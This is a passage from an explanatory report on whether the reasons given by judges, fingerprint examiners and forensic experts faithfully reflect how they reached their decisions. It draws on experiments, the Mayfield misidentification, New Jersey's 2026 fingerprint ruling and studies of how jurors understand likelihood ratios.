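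Researchers can detect bias only by comparing many decisions. If judges consistently find that disagreeable landlords caused more damage than pleasant ones, the pattern suggests that they are adjusting their findings on causation to fit the award. But real cases differ in many ways, so a researcher who found this pattern in court records would still have to rule out the possibility that disagreeable landlords really do cause more damage.

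### Writing the reasons before deciding

Requiring judges to give reasons might improve their decisions even if the reasons are an unreliable account of what caused those decisions. A judge who tries to write an opinion may discover that she has no good argument for the result she wanted, and change her mind. Whether this happens probably depends on when she writes the opinion.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing down reasons reduces bias in three experiments with Chinese judges. In the first, some judges read information designed to make them dislike the defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding, and others went straight to the decision. The unpleasant information made significantly less difference to the judges who wrote first.

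In the second experiment, Liu made judges wait and deliberate before deciding, without asking for reasons, and this reduced bias to a similar degree. The benefit may therefore come mainly from taking more time to think rather than from putting the reasons into words.

The third experiment examined what happens when someone else writes the reasons, as when an American judge has a law clerk draft an opinion. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases. This suggests that a court can issue a well-reasoned opinion in every case and still lose the benefit of having judges work through the reasons themselves.

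Liu's earlier doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), isolates the effect of the order more clearly. It reports four experiments with a total of 184 judges. In the first, the judges considered a case in which a poor man injured a pedestrian while taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters had broken. The pedestrian spent 56 days in hospital, and the law required the man to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. All the judges gave both a verdict and reasons, but half wrote the reasons first. Those judges were more inclined to apply the law and less inclined to reduce the payment out of sympathy.

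The other three experiments varied the formality of the task. Judges also decided more cautiously when the legal arguments were in formal legal language, or when they first had to define a difficult legal term unrelated to the case. Telling them that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions in class made no difference. The effect of the irrelevant definition again suggests that judges can benefit from slowing down, whatever they write while doing so. But each of these results needs repeating, because the experiments averaged only 46 judges each.

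Whether a judge writes her reasons before or after deciding matters for their faithfulness as well as for bias. Reasons she writes beforehand can influence the decision and so may be among its real causes, but reasons she first thinks of afterwards cannot. Writing first doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because she may already have made up her mind when she saw the defendant's name. In the Chinese version of the war-crimes appeal, the judges knew from the start that they would have to give reasons, but the box for the verdict came above the space for reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise found no benefit when people had to justify estimates they had already made.

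A judge who becomes more careful may also become more rigid. In the motorcycle case, the judges who wrote first followed the rule more closely, but some people would prefer a court that spared the man part of the payment. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four pre-registered experiments around hard cases, in which a legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. They separate two effects that are easy to confuse. Judges may become less vulnerable to bias, such as bias against a landlord with a bad character, and they may also become less willing to depart from a formal rule, even when a debtor's poverty might make it just to do so.

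Katz and Zamir also designed the experiments to test whether a court's departure from a rule in a hard case leads later judges to depart from it in easy cases, and whether having to give reasons strengthens or weakens this effect. This bears on Schauer's argument that a judge who gives a reason commits herself in future cases. If he is right, a written reason for sparing one poor debtor could shape decisions about debtors with much less sympathetic cases.

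### A language model that writes the reasons afterwards

In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2024) report that judges at a court in Shenzhen, in southern China, make an initial decision, have a language model draft reasoning to support it, and then revise the draft into the final judgment. This order is almost the reverse of the one that reduced bias in Liu's experiments. Liu and Li describe the court as arguably the first in the world to generate opinions systematically with a language model. They expect the same order to persist elsewhere however much the technology improves, because judges will remain responsible for the outcome.

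Liu and Li worry that a persuasive draft will strengthen whatever the judge already believed, including her mistakes. Their experiment with real judges found mixed evidence for this. The worry is plausible because delegated writing reinforced bias in the earlier experiment. A model can also produce a draft in seconds, so a judge loses the delay that seems to have helped. But a judge who revises a draft carefully may notice a weakness in the argument that she would have missed in her own writing.

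Appeal is the purpose of written reasons that suffers least when a model gives them instead of a judge, because a higher court can check a model's argument as easily as a judge's. The losing party also has something specific to challenge. If the model cites a law that does not apply or misstates the evidence, the appeals court can correct the error.

Judges can also remain consistent when a model drafts their opinions, if they treat the published reasons as their own. The commitment Schauer describes does not depend on who drafted the sentence. But a model may state a reason more broadly than the judge intended. It might write that courts should reduce damages for any defendant in financial difficulty, when she had in mind only this man and his pregnant wife. If she doesn't notice the difference while revising, she will have to explain in a later case why the broader reason does not apply.

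Having a model write the opinion does the most harm to finding errors. Suppose a judge awards a tenant too much because she dislikes the landlord, and a model then drafts an explanation of the award based on the tenant's hotel bills and moving costs. A reviewer can check the arithmetic, but the opinion contains no trace of the judge's dislike, and she never had to find out whether she could justify the figure herself. Judges who write their own opinions can also hide a bias, as the war-crimes appeal suggests, but writing gives them a chance to discover it.

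The effect on respect is less clear. A draft that answers every argument in the file looks like strong evidence that the court heard the parties, but a model can write one even if the judge read only half the file. The losing party might reasonably feel deceived if it learned how the court produced the draft.

A court could keep the software and still recover some of what is lost when the opinion is drafted after the decision. It could require each judge, before deciding, to write a few lines on the main facts and rules she expects to matter and save them with the file. The model could then draft the opinion from both the notes and the result. The notes might be no more faithful than other reasons, but the judge would have written them while they could still change her mind.

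## Fingerprint examiners and the features they mark

Some forensic laboratories already use a safeguard like the judge's notes. Their fingerprint examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's print. If they change the record later, a reviewer can compare the two versions to see which grounds they recorded before seeing the suspect's print. Researchers at the FBI and the research company Noblis have used such records to study how 170 examiners support their conclusions.

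### How an examiner compares two prints

Fingerprint examiners usually follow a four-step method called ACE-V. In *analysis*, the examiner looks only at the latent print, the mark left at the scene, and decides whether it has enough clear detail to be useful. In *comparison*, she puts it next to an exemplar, a print taken from a known person, and looks for features that correspond or conflict. In *evaluation*, she chooses between identification (the prints come from the same finger), exclusion (they do not) and inconclusive. In *verification*, a second examiner checks the conclusion. According to *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020), US laboratories require this check for identifications, but only some check other conclusions.

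Examiners rely mostly on minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. To explain an identification, an examiner typically points to the minutiae that the two prints share. At a burglary trial described in *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), an opinion by Chief Justice Stuart Rabner of the New Jersey Supreme Court, a police lieutenant testified that he had found 34 matching points between one latent print and the defendant's right middle finger. For four other latent prints, he had found between 18 and 26.

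The marked minutiae are a faithful explanation only if they led the examiner to her conclusion. She might instead recognise the overall pattern, decide that the prints match, and then collect minutiae to support the decision. She might also see a minutia in a smudged latent print only because the exemplar has one in that position.

### Markings that changed after examiners saw the exemplar

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) measured how often the exemplar changed what examiners marked. Each of the 170 examiners received 22 pairs of prints. The two prints came from the same finger in 17 pairs and from different fingers in five, but the examiners did not know these proportions.

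The software first showed the latent print alone. The examiner coloured the image to show how clear each area was, marked all the minutiae she could see, and judged whether the print was usable. The software showed the exemplar only after she had finished these steps. She could then revise her markings of the latent print, and the software saved both versions.

Across 2,957 comparisons, examiners left 87% of their original minutiae in place, moved 6% slightly and deleted 7%. They also added new minutiae equal to 17% of the original number. The changes depended heavily on the conclusion.

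| Prints and conclusion | Comparisons | Share in which the examiner added or deleted minutiae | Added minutiae, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, identification | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 554 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, exclusion (an error) | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers, inconclusive | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different fingers, exclusion | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |

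The table excludes the experiment's only false identification. All 170 examiners added or deleted minutiae in at least some comparisons.

Some identifications depended on few features the examiner had marked in advance. Examiners made 140 identifications with eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, and in 93 of these they had added at least one of those minutiae after seeing the exemplar.

### Grounds or rationalisations

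A minutia added during comparison can be a valid reason for an examiner's conclusion. She may notice a fork in the exemplar, look back at the latent print, and find a faint fork she had overlooked. But she may also read a fork into a smudge because she now expects one, and the finished markings would look the same in both cases.

Many of the additions were probably real features. Examiners added far more minutiae when the exemplar came from the same finger as the latent print, even when they could not reach a conclusion. A panel of examiners later reviewed a small sample of the changes and found most reasonable, but also found a few features that nobody could have detected in the latent print without the exemplar.

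There is also evidence that examiners sometimes decide first and mark afterwards. British examiners once had to find 16 matching points. Ulery and colleagues cite earlier researchers who described how these examiners reached an "inner conviction" and then used the exemplar to "tease the points out" of the latent print. In the American experiment, examiners rarely stopped just short of the number of minutiae that usually goes with an identification. If they had counted first and decided afterwards, some should have ended up just below that number. The gap makes more sense if examiners who had already decided kept looking until they had enough.

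When an examiner records her analysis before seeing the exemplar, the exemplar cannot have suggested the minutiae she marked, so a reviewer can concentrate on those she added later. The record does not fully separate grounds from rationalisations, however, because she may not have used every early marking in her decision, and a late addition may have settled it. The software also treated comparison and evaluation as a single stage, so it did not record whether an examiner made up her mind before or after adding a minutia.

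Some of the changes also reflect working habits. Many laboratories do not require detailed markings, and in some, examiners mark only enough of the latent print to show that it is usable before moving on. An examiner with this habit would add many minutiae later, including some she had seen from the start.

A counterfactual test would be more direct. Researchers could digitally blur a minutia that examiners usually cite and check whether fewer of them identify the print. The same test would suit forensic face examiners, who also compare images feature by feature. If an examiner cites the shape of an ear, researchers could hide the ear in both photographs and see whether her conclusion changes.

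Having to mark features may affect the conclusion. Before seeing an exemplar, examiners could rate a latent print as good enough to rule people out but not to identify anyone. When they gave a print this rating and then saw an exemplar from the same finger, they made an identification 26% of the time, compared with 1.8% in an earlier test that did not require markings. For the 83 pairs of prints used in both tests, the figures were 24% and 3%.

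NIST worried that putting a judgment into words can interfere with it. Here, marking features may have helped, since all 103 of these identifications were correct. But examiners saw relatively few pairs from different fingers, so the experiment was a weak test of whether detailed marking also produces more false identifications.

### Two false identifications

The examiner who made the experiment's only false identification first marked 17 minutiae on the latent print. After seeing the exemplar, this examiner deleted 16 of them, moved the other one and added 13. None of the original 17 stayed in place, and the final version had 14. The examiner rated the comparison as easy. Of the ten other examiners who saw the same pair, eight excluded it and two found it inconclusive.

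Someone who saw only the final markings would have had little reason to doubt them. The saved analysis shows that the examiner had marked almost none of the features supporting the conclusion before seeing the exemplar. But this examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, and other examiners sometimes made extensive changes before correct identifications. Ulery and colleagues therefore concluded that such changes predict errors poorly, but suggested that laboratories could look for examiners who make unusually many.

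A much more serious error followed the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, which killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI an image of it. A database search produced a list of possible matches, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, and colleagues agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

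The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in a 2006 report. The examiners had begun with real evidence, finding as many as ten points on which the two prints were unusually similar. But a search through millions of prints is likely to turn up someone whose finger closely resembles the one that left the mark, so a striking resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if the police had found the suspect some other way.

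The examiners then started to find more features in the latent print. Ulery and colleagues quote the Inspector General's conclusion that these features were "suggested to the examiners by features in the Mayfield prints" and were not really there. The first examiner also reinterpreted five of the seven points he had marked during his analysis of the latent print, bringing them closer to Mayfield's.

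One real difference between two prints is enough to rule out an identification, however many similarities there are, but a smear or uneven pressure can also make prints from the same finger look different. The upper left part of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger, and the FBI examiners explained the mismatch by supposing that this part came from a separate touch. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2016) note in *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* that whether the mark came from one touch or two was one of the main points in dispute.

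Double touches do occur, so the explanation was plausible. The examiners erred by accepting it because it saved the identification, without enough independent evidence of a second touch. If an examiner can explain away any difference once she believes that two prints match, a court can learn very little from the absence of unexplained differences. The colleagues who checked the identification knew what the first examiner had concluded, and they did not prevent the error.

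### The same conclusion for different reasons

In a 2016 paper, Ulery and colleagues tested whether different examiners mark much the same minutiae, as they should if markings simply record what is in a print. They used the markings that the 170 examiners had made before seeing the exemplar, with about 12 examiners marking each latent print. A computer program grouped markings that were very close together and counted them as the same minutia.

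For each of the 44,941 markings, the researchers calculated what percentage of the other examiners had marked the same minutia. The median was 82% in areas that the examiner had coloured as clear and 46% in unclear areas. Of the 10,324 separate minutiae, 41% were marked by only one examiner.

Examiners who reached the same conclusion also gave partly different grounds for it. When two examiners both identified a print and one matched a minutia to the exemplar, the other matched it too 76% of the time if the minutia was in a clear area and 57% of the time if it was not.

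Both explanations can still be true, because a print may contain 30 usable minutiae and two examiners can honestly rely on different sets of 12. Some of the disagreement came from unfamiliar software, different views about what counts as a minutia, and the researchers' choice of difficult prints. Fingerprint examiners have traditionally thought it does not matter which features they use as long as they agree on the answer. But it may matter a good deal to a defendant, whose expert can challenge only the features the prosecution's examiner cites.

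Examiners explained exclusions in much less detail. The researchers told them to mark any discrepancy that supported an exclusion, but the examiners marked one in only 29% of cases. They agreed on which points were discrepant barely more often than expected by chance, and other examiners marked 11% of these points as matching. The researchers suggest that an examiner may see that the ridges flow differently without being able to locate the difference at a single point. If so, the most faithful explanation would be a vague one, and asking for specific points on a form would encourage a less faithful one.

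### Why examiners reach different conclusions

An earlier paper from the same experiment found that the number of corresponding minutiae was the main factor associated with identification. When one examiner identified a print and another found the same pair inconclusive, the first had usually marked more corresponding minutiae. We would expect this if the minutiae produce the decision, but also if examiners mark more of them once they have decided on an identification.

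Hicklin and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in four sets of data, the largest from a test published in 2011 in which 169 examiners made 17,121 comparisons. They found that examiners need different amounts of evidence to reach a conclusion. One examiner identified 69% of a set of same-finger pairs, while the others who saw those pairs identified 41%. This examiner also wrongly excluded slightly fewer pairs than the others, so the extra identifications probably reflected skill. Another examiner who reached conclusions unusually often wrongly excluded 33% of same-finger pairs, compared with 5.5% for the others.

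Examiners' explanations leave out these personal thresholds. An examiner who lists nine matching minutiae gives the evidence for an identification but does not explain why nine were enough. That may depend on how the examiner weighs the harm of accusing an innocent person against the harm of missing a guilty one. Hicklin and colleagues do not think examiners apply explicit criteria, and add that "possibly not all criteria are even articulable".

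Examiners also disagree with themselves, mostly when the evidence is close to their own threshold. Let p be the probability that an examiner rates a particular latent print as good enough for an identification. If she sees it twice and judges it independently each time, the probability that she changes her answer is

1 − [p² + (1 − p)²]

For p = 0.9, this is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. For a print on which she is equally likely to give either answer (p = 0.5), it is 0.5. When examiners saw the same prints again, they changed their answers about as often as this formula predicts. Most of the disagreement not explained by the print's difficulty or the examiner's usual threshold therefore came from examiners being inconsistent with themselves.

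An explanation of such a borderline decision can describe the print accurately and still leave out what caused the decision. The print was the same both times, so its features alone can't explain why the examiner accepted it in March and rejected it in October.

### Accuracy and consistency

The 2011 test measured whether examiners' conclusions were correct, regardless of their reasons. Examiners made a false identification in 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers and a false exclusion in 7.5% of comparisons between prints of the same finger. Five of the 169 examiners accounted for the six false identifications. Each examiner saw only about 30 pairs of prints from different fingers, too few to show whether those five were worse than their colleagues or unlucky.

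These rates depend on the prints. In a later test, 121 examiners compared pairs chosen partly because they had caused errors or seemed likely to. False identifications rose to 0.94% and false exclusions to 22%. One examiner made six of the ten false identifications, four of them on pairs of clear exemplars. Eye-tracking data showed that this examiner had compared the prints in detail and taken longer than others, so rushing did not cause the errors.

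Examiners' conclusions were fairly consistent. In a retest several months later, 72 examiners from the 2011 test repeated 89.1% of their identifications. When the prints came from the same finger, a different examiner reproduced 87% of identifications. Conclusions therefore seem more reproducible than the markings that support them, but the comparison is rough because examiners choose from only a few conclusions and can place marks in many locations.

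These results fit NIST's observation that people can be accurate at a task without being able to say exactly how they do it. An examiner who recognises matches at a glance and marks the minutiae afterwards could have an excellent record. A court might reasonably trust her conclusions but would gain little from cross-examining her about the minutiae.

### "Inconclusive" as a statement of knowledge limits

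Fingerprint examiners can meet NIST's knowledge limits principle either by rejecting a latent print as having no value before comparing it or by calling the comparison inconclusive.

Examiners have some sense of where their limits are. They took longer on decisions near their personal thresholds and rated those decisions as more difficult. Exclusions they found difficult were also more often wrong. But this sense sometimes fails badly, as it did for the examiner who rated a false identification as easy. In the 2011 test, 65% of examiners said they were not aware of ever having made a false exclusion in training, testing or casework, but 72% of these examiners made at least one during the test.

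Nobody can say objectively when "inconclusive" is the right answer. Researchers know which finger left each print, but not whether the print contains enough information to justify a conclusion, so they can only compare an examiner's answers with those of her colleagues. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" too readily will avoid errors, but may fail to clear an innocent suspect.

A report of "inconclusive" conveys the examiner's uncertainty, but it can also leave out useful information about which way she leans. In the test with difficult pairs, Hicklin and colleagues let examiners say which way they were leaning. When the prints came from the same finger, about 15% of answers were "inconclusive, leaning towards identification" and 6% were "inconclusive, leaning towards exclusion". When the prints came from different fingers, the figures were about 1% and 7%. The examiners' leanings were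 right much more often than wrong.

### What New Jersey's courts now ask

On 29 June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence before letting a jury hear it. The defendant, French Lee, had been convicted of burgling the same restaurant twice in September 2018. Only the fingerprints directly linked him to the crimes.

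Lee's lawyer had relied on two critical reports, from the National Academy of Sciences in 2009 and from a council of presidential advisers in 2016. She objected to the examiners' reasoning, arguing that there is no agreed number of minutiae for an identification, that the method depends on subjective judgment, and that the second examiner knows what the first concluded. She also cited error rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 from two studies, but these were the upper limits of the council's estimates. The rates the council calculated were 1 in 604 for the 2011 FBI and Noblis test and 1 in 24 for the other study.

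The trial judge admitted the evidence mainly because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for more than a century and federal courts had found the method reliable. Rabner held that this was not enough. Under the state's rule on expert evidence, the prosecution must show that the field is advanced enough for an expert's testimony to be sufficiently reliable. Judges consider whether the methodology is sound, how strong its reasoning is, and how accurate it is in practice. They can also consider whether researchers have tested and published it, its error rate, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

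The prosecution could meet this standard without showing that the lieutenant's explanation was faithful. Good evidence that examiners using ACE-V rarely make false identifications would help its case even if those examiners often add minutiae after making up their minds. A jury cannot tell from the count of 34 matching points alone how many of them the lieutenant had seen before he looked at Lee's print.

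The court took no position on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable, and it left Lee's conviction in place for now. If it finds the evidence unreliable, the conviction cannot stand. It appointed a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to hold the hearing, and an order from the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026) recalled him to service from 1 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, or until the court orders otherwise. If he finds the evidence admissible, he must also advise whether courts should limit its use and whether judges need new instructions for juries. Courts could, for example, require examiners to disclose which minutiae they marked before they saw the suspect's print.

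## How jurors understand forensic experts' explanations

A fingerprint examiner could describe exactly how she reached her conclusion and still mislead a jury. Jurors rarely have the training to check her work, so they rely heavily on their interpretation of what she says. Phillips and colleagues treat such testimony as a close human parallel to an AI system's explanation to a user.

Their conclusion that people fail the meaningful principle rests mainly on a 2015 report by Jackson, Kaye and colleagues, *Communicating the Results of Forensic Science Examinations*, which found that proposed improvements to testimony had inconsistent results. A second review they cite describes an experiment by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks on the vocabulary of forensic dentists. The dentists used "reasonable scientific certainty" for their strongest conclusion and "match", which meant only some similarity, for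 their weakest. Laypeople who rated the strength of each term from 0 to 100 gave "match" the highest average rating, 86, and "probable" the lowest, 57.

### Four ways to report one match

Suppose a burglar leaves a trace of DNA on a window latch, and the laboratory recovers only part of the DNA profile. This partial profile matches the defendant but would also match about one in 1,000 unrelated people. An expert could report this in at least four ways.

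| Form | What the expert might tell the jury |
|---|---|
| Identification | "The DNA on the latch came from the defendant." |
| Verbal scale | "The findings provide strong support for the defendant being the source, rather than an unrelated person." |
| Likelihood ratio | "The findings are 1,000 times more likely if the defendant is the source than if an unrelated person is." |
| Random-match probability | "The probability that a randomly chosen unrelated person would match is 1 in 1,000." |

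The likelihood ratio compares how probable the findings are under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(findings, if the defendant is the source) / P(findings, if someone else is the source)

The likelihood ratio here is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. The numerator is 1 because the true source would certainly match, and the denominator is the random-match probability, so in this case the ratio and the random-match probability contain the same information. With fingerprints, handwriting or voices, two samples from one person are never quite alike, so the numerator is no longer 1 and the random-match probability alone is not enough to calculate the ratio.

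The verbal scale puts ranges of likelihood ratios into words. On one European scale, "moderate support" covers ratios from 10 to 100, and "strong support" covers 1,000 to 10,000. These boundaries are arbitrary and differ between scales.

An identification goes further than the other three. Thompson (2018), in *How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?*, describes it as the result of a two-step analysis in which the expert first decides that the features correspond, then that they are unique to one source. In the burglary, the second step would be a mistake because a town of 10,000 people probably contains about ten others who match.

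### Mistaking the likelihood ratio for the probability of guilt

A likelihood ratio tells jurors how much to change their minds, so what they should believe afterwards depends on what they believed before:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose any of the town's 10,000 adults could have left the DNA, and there is no other evidence against the defendant. The odds that he is the source start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, since about 10 other adults in the town would also match.

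An expert might testify that the DNA results are 1,000 times more likely if the DNA on a window latch is the defendant's than if it is someone else's. A juror may mistake this for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the DNA is his, a probability of about 99.9%. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. She makes a further mistake if she takes 99.9% as the probability that he is guilty, because he might have touched the latch while cleaning the window a week earlier.

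If other evidence had already made it as likely as not that the DNA was his, the correct odds would be 1,000 to 1, and the juror would get the right answer by the wrong method. Researchers running the experiments therefore cannot tell whether such a juror has understood the expert.

### How laypeople respond to numbers

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants, some alongside other forms. Many of the experiments asked participants for their odds before and after they received the expert's conclusion. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio that participants effectively used, which researchers can compare with the one the expert stated.

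People almost always gave the evidence far too little weight by this measure. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten. Individuals varied widely, but the way the strength was expressed made little difference. In one experiment by Bali and colleagues, participants read a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability or a verbal statement, each expressing a strength of 100, and the median effective ratio was below ten for all three.

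People also seem to sort the numbers into small and large. In an experiment by Martire and colleagues, a ratio of 450 had more effect than one of 4.5, but a ratio of 495,000 had no more effect than 450. Ribeiro and colleagues tested five values and found that people responded about equally to 5 and 55, and to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that a threshold may lie between 100 and 450. If so, a juror would treat a fairly rare match the same as an extraordinarily rare one.

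Random-match probabilities cause a different problem, because smaller numbers mean stronger evidence. When Thompson and colleagues asked people in 2018 to compare two such probabilities, 18% thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. Wording also affects how strong the evidence seems. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) describes work by Gigerenzer's research group on two ways of stating the same figure. A 1 in 100,000 probability of a chance match sounds conclusive, but it sounds much weaker when the expert adds that about 20 adults in a city of 2 million would match.

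Jurors often cannot do the arithmetic needed to work out how many people would match a piece of forensic evidence. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks asked people how many residents of a city of 500,000 would have hair indistinguishable from a hair found at a crime scene. Fewer than half answered correctly after the easiest form of testimony, and only about a quarter did when they had to multiply 500,000 by 0.001.

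It is less clear how often jurors commit the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Newman showed people two versions of it, and at least one was accepted as correct by 86% of those who had read a likelihood ratio, 78% of those who had read a random-match probability, and 26% of those who had read a verbal statement. But the false versions looked much like the numerical testimony, so people may not have noticed the difference. When Nance and Morris asked former jurors and people from jury pools for their own probabilities, only 2% to 9% gave the answer the fallacy would produce.

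### How laypeople respond to words

Verbal scales spare people the arithmetic, but people do not reliably tell the levels apart. In the experiments Eldridge reviews, average ratings rose with the scale, but the ratings for neighbouring levels overlapped. People treated "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong" as nearly interchangeable, although on the European scale "strong" can mean a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and "extremely strong" means at least a million.

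If an expert reports "weak or limited support" for the prosecution, a juror may conclude that the evidence favours the defence. Martire and colleagues found that 64% of participants who received only the words did this, compared with 13% of those who received a number. The inference may be sensible, since in conversation people seldom call support weak unless they mean to play it down.

### When giving evidence less weight is reasonable

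A juror who gives a one-in-a-million match less weight than the expert intended may have understood it perfectly well. Laboratories make mistakes, and Eldridge notes that a false match is generally far more likely to come from an error than from coincidence. Suppose a laboratory always reports a match for the true source but also wrongly reports one for one innocent person in 1,000. The likelihood ratio for its report is then about

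1 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 999

The juror should therefore treat the report as about 1,000 times, not a million times, more likely if the defendant is the source. People in Thompson and Newman's experiment gave the same stated ratio less weight for shoe prints than for DNA, possibly because they doubted that shoe prints could be so informative.

Also, participants in seven of the 17 papers judged guilt rather than the source of the trace. Someone who accepts that the DNA is the defendant's can still doubt that he committed the burglary, so people probably understand the experts better than the experiments suggest. But an effective ratio below ten would make sense only if people thought errors or innocent explanations were very common. Neither possibility explains why people treat weak evidence as pointing the other way or misread the direction of a random-match probability.

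### Satisfaction with an explanation

Researchers can also ask jurors how good an explanation was. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three online experiments with 1,853 mock jurors in total. Each juror read about a patrol officer accused of murdering a young woman, including an expert's testimony that DNA on her car door handle was his. The jurors gave a verdict, then rated the expert's expertise and how satisfying the explanation was.

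Jurors who were more satisfied rated the expert more highly and convicted more often. Each extra point on the seven-point satisfaction scale was associated with 88% higher odds of a guilty verdict in the first experiment, 53% in the second and 44% in the third. A doctorate made the expert seem more knowledgeable in all three experiments but had no significant effect on verdicts.

These figures don't show that satisfaction changed anyone's verdict. The jurors gave their verdicts first, so those who had decided to convict may have liked the explanation because it supported their verdict.

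The third experiment tested cause and effect by changing how the expert spoke. Half of the 738 jurors read a version with the same findings and reasoning, but in which the expert spoke less fluently and confidently and often said "like". These jurors were less satisfied on average (5.67 versus 6.06) and thought the expert less knowledgeable. The change in style had no significant overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues found an indirect effect through perceived expertise, but the link between perceived expertise and verdicts was still only a correlation.

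Jurors' satisfaction is a risky measure of an explanation because it can rise when only the delivery improves. Like other plausibility ratings, it does not measure whether the explanation is faithful to the expert's actual reasoning, and a confident rationalisation may satisfy jurors more than an honest account of the expert's doubts. An expert who wanted high ratings would have a reason to leave out the chance of error.

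### What forensic reports leave out

Most of this research concerns likelihood ratios, but jurors seldom hear them in many kinds of cases. Examiners of fingerprints, shoe prints and firearms typically report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. In proficiency tests across eight disciplines, including glass, paint and handwriting, the great majority of examiners' conclusions were also categorical.

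Cole and Barno (2020), in *Probabilistic Reporting in Criminal Cases in the United States*, found that probabilities were rare in American reports too. Examiners mostly followed the standards of their own disciplines, so the standards are part of the problem. When examiners did report a probability, they usually gave a subjective judgment, in words, of how probable it was that the two items had the same source. But the burglary example shows that nobody can work out that probability from the forensic findings alone, because it also depends on the other evidence, which is for the jury to assess.

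According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, Cole and Barno also found that most reports in the pattern-matching disciplines did not account for the probability of error. A juror cannot tell from such a report how likely its conclusion is to be wrong.

### The FBI's hair testimony

Jurors can also understand an expert perfectly and still be misled because she claims too much. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope. They could say that a hair from a crime scene looked like the defendant's, but they had no data on how many other people's hair looked the same. In April 2015, the FBI and the US Justice Department announced the first results of a review of the examiners' testimony from before 2000, which they conducted with two organisations that represent defendants' interests.

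The reviewers found 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution, and the examiner made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them (96%). Defendants received death sentences in at least 35 of the 268 cases, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those. Of the 28 examiners whose work they reviewed, 26 had made scientifically invalid statements in testimony or reports.

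The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. Some examiners claimed or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Some gave a probability without data to support it. Others cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers as evidence that they were right, although an examiner who never learns of her mistakes can repeat them thousands of times.

All three violate NIST's knowledge limits principle. Besides "inconclusive," an examiner could have reported a similarity and said that she did not know how common it was. The limits were evident in a study published in 2002, in which FBI scientists used DNA to check 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person and found that nine came from someone else. An invalid statement shows that the jury heard a stronger case than the science supported, but not that the defendant was innocent, because there may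 have been other evidence.

### Reforms and their results

The Justice Department has since adopted standard wording for its experts. Its rules for fingerprint testimony forbid examiners to claim that a print came from one person and no one else, that their method is infallible, or that the number of comparisons they have made proves their accuracy. Such limits would rule out much of the faulty testimony about hair. But examiners can still report an "identification", which the rules define as an opinion that the evidence very strongly supports a common source. Jurors may give the word its ordinary meaning, as they did when dentists reported a "match".

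Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell tested the wording of fingerprint testimony in 2013. They found that laypeople gave a match about the same weight whether the examiner simply declared it or made a bolder claim, but gave it less weight if the examiner admitted that an error was possible. Requiring experts to disclose possible errors may therefore affect how jurors weigh a match more than banning exaggerated phrases would.

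The 2025 interpretation part of ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, supports expressing likelihood ratios in words, and the reporting part recommends showing readers the whole verbal scale. People sometimes reverse weak evidence, taking evidence for one side as evidence for the other. Martire and colleagues found that showing the scale reduced the share of people who did this from 64% to 32%. But the ratios implied by people's changes in belief were still not close to the stated ones, and giving a number alone led to fewer reversals than showing the scale. Critics also worry that a scale running past a million makes a ratio of 1,000 look unimpressive, even when it is enough to settle the case.

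Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, found little benefit from explaining the ratio. They showed people videos of an expert giving a ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation of what it meant. After excluding people who had started with even odds, because their answers were ambiguous, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation used the stated ratio correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. The prosecutor's fallacy could account for the answers of 13% of the first group and 17% of the second, a difference too small to show that the explanation helped.

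More teaching might work better. Gigerenzer's group improved people's reasoning about probabilities with a two-hour course, but a trial leaves little time for one. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* reports more promising results with a video designed to help jurors assess forensic testimony.

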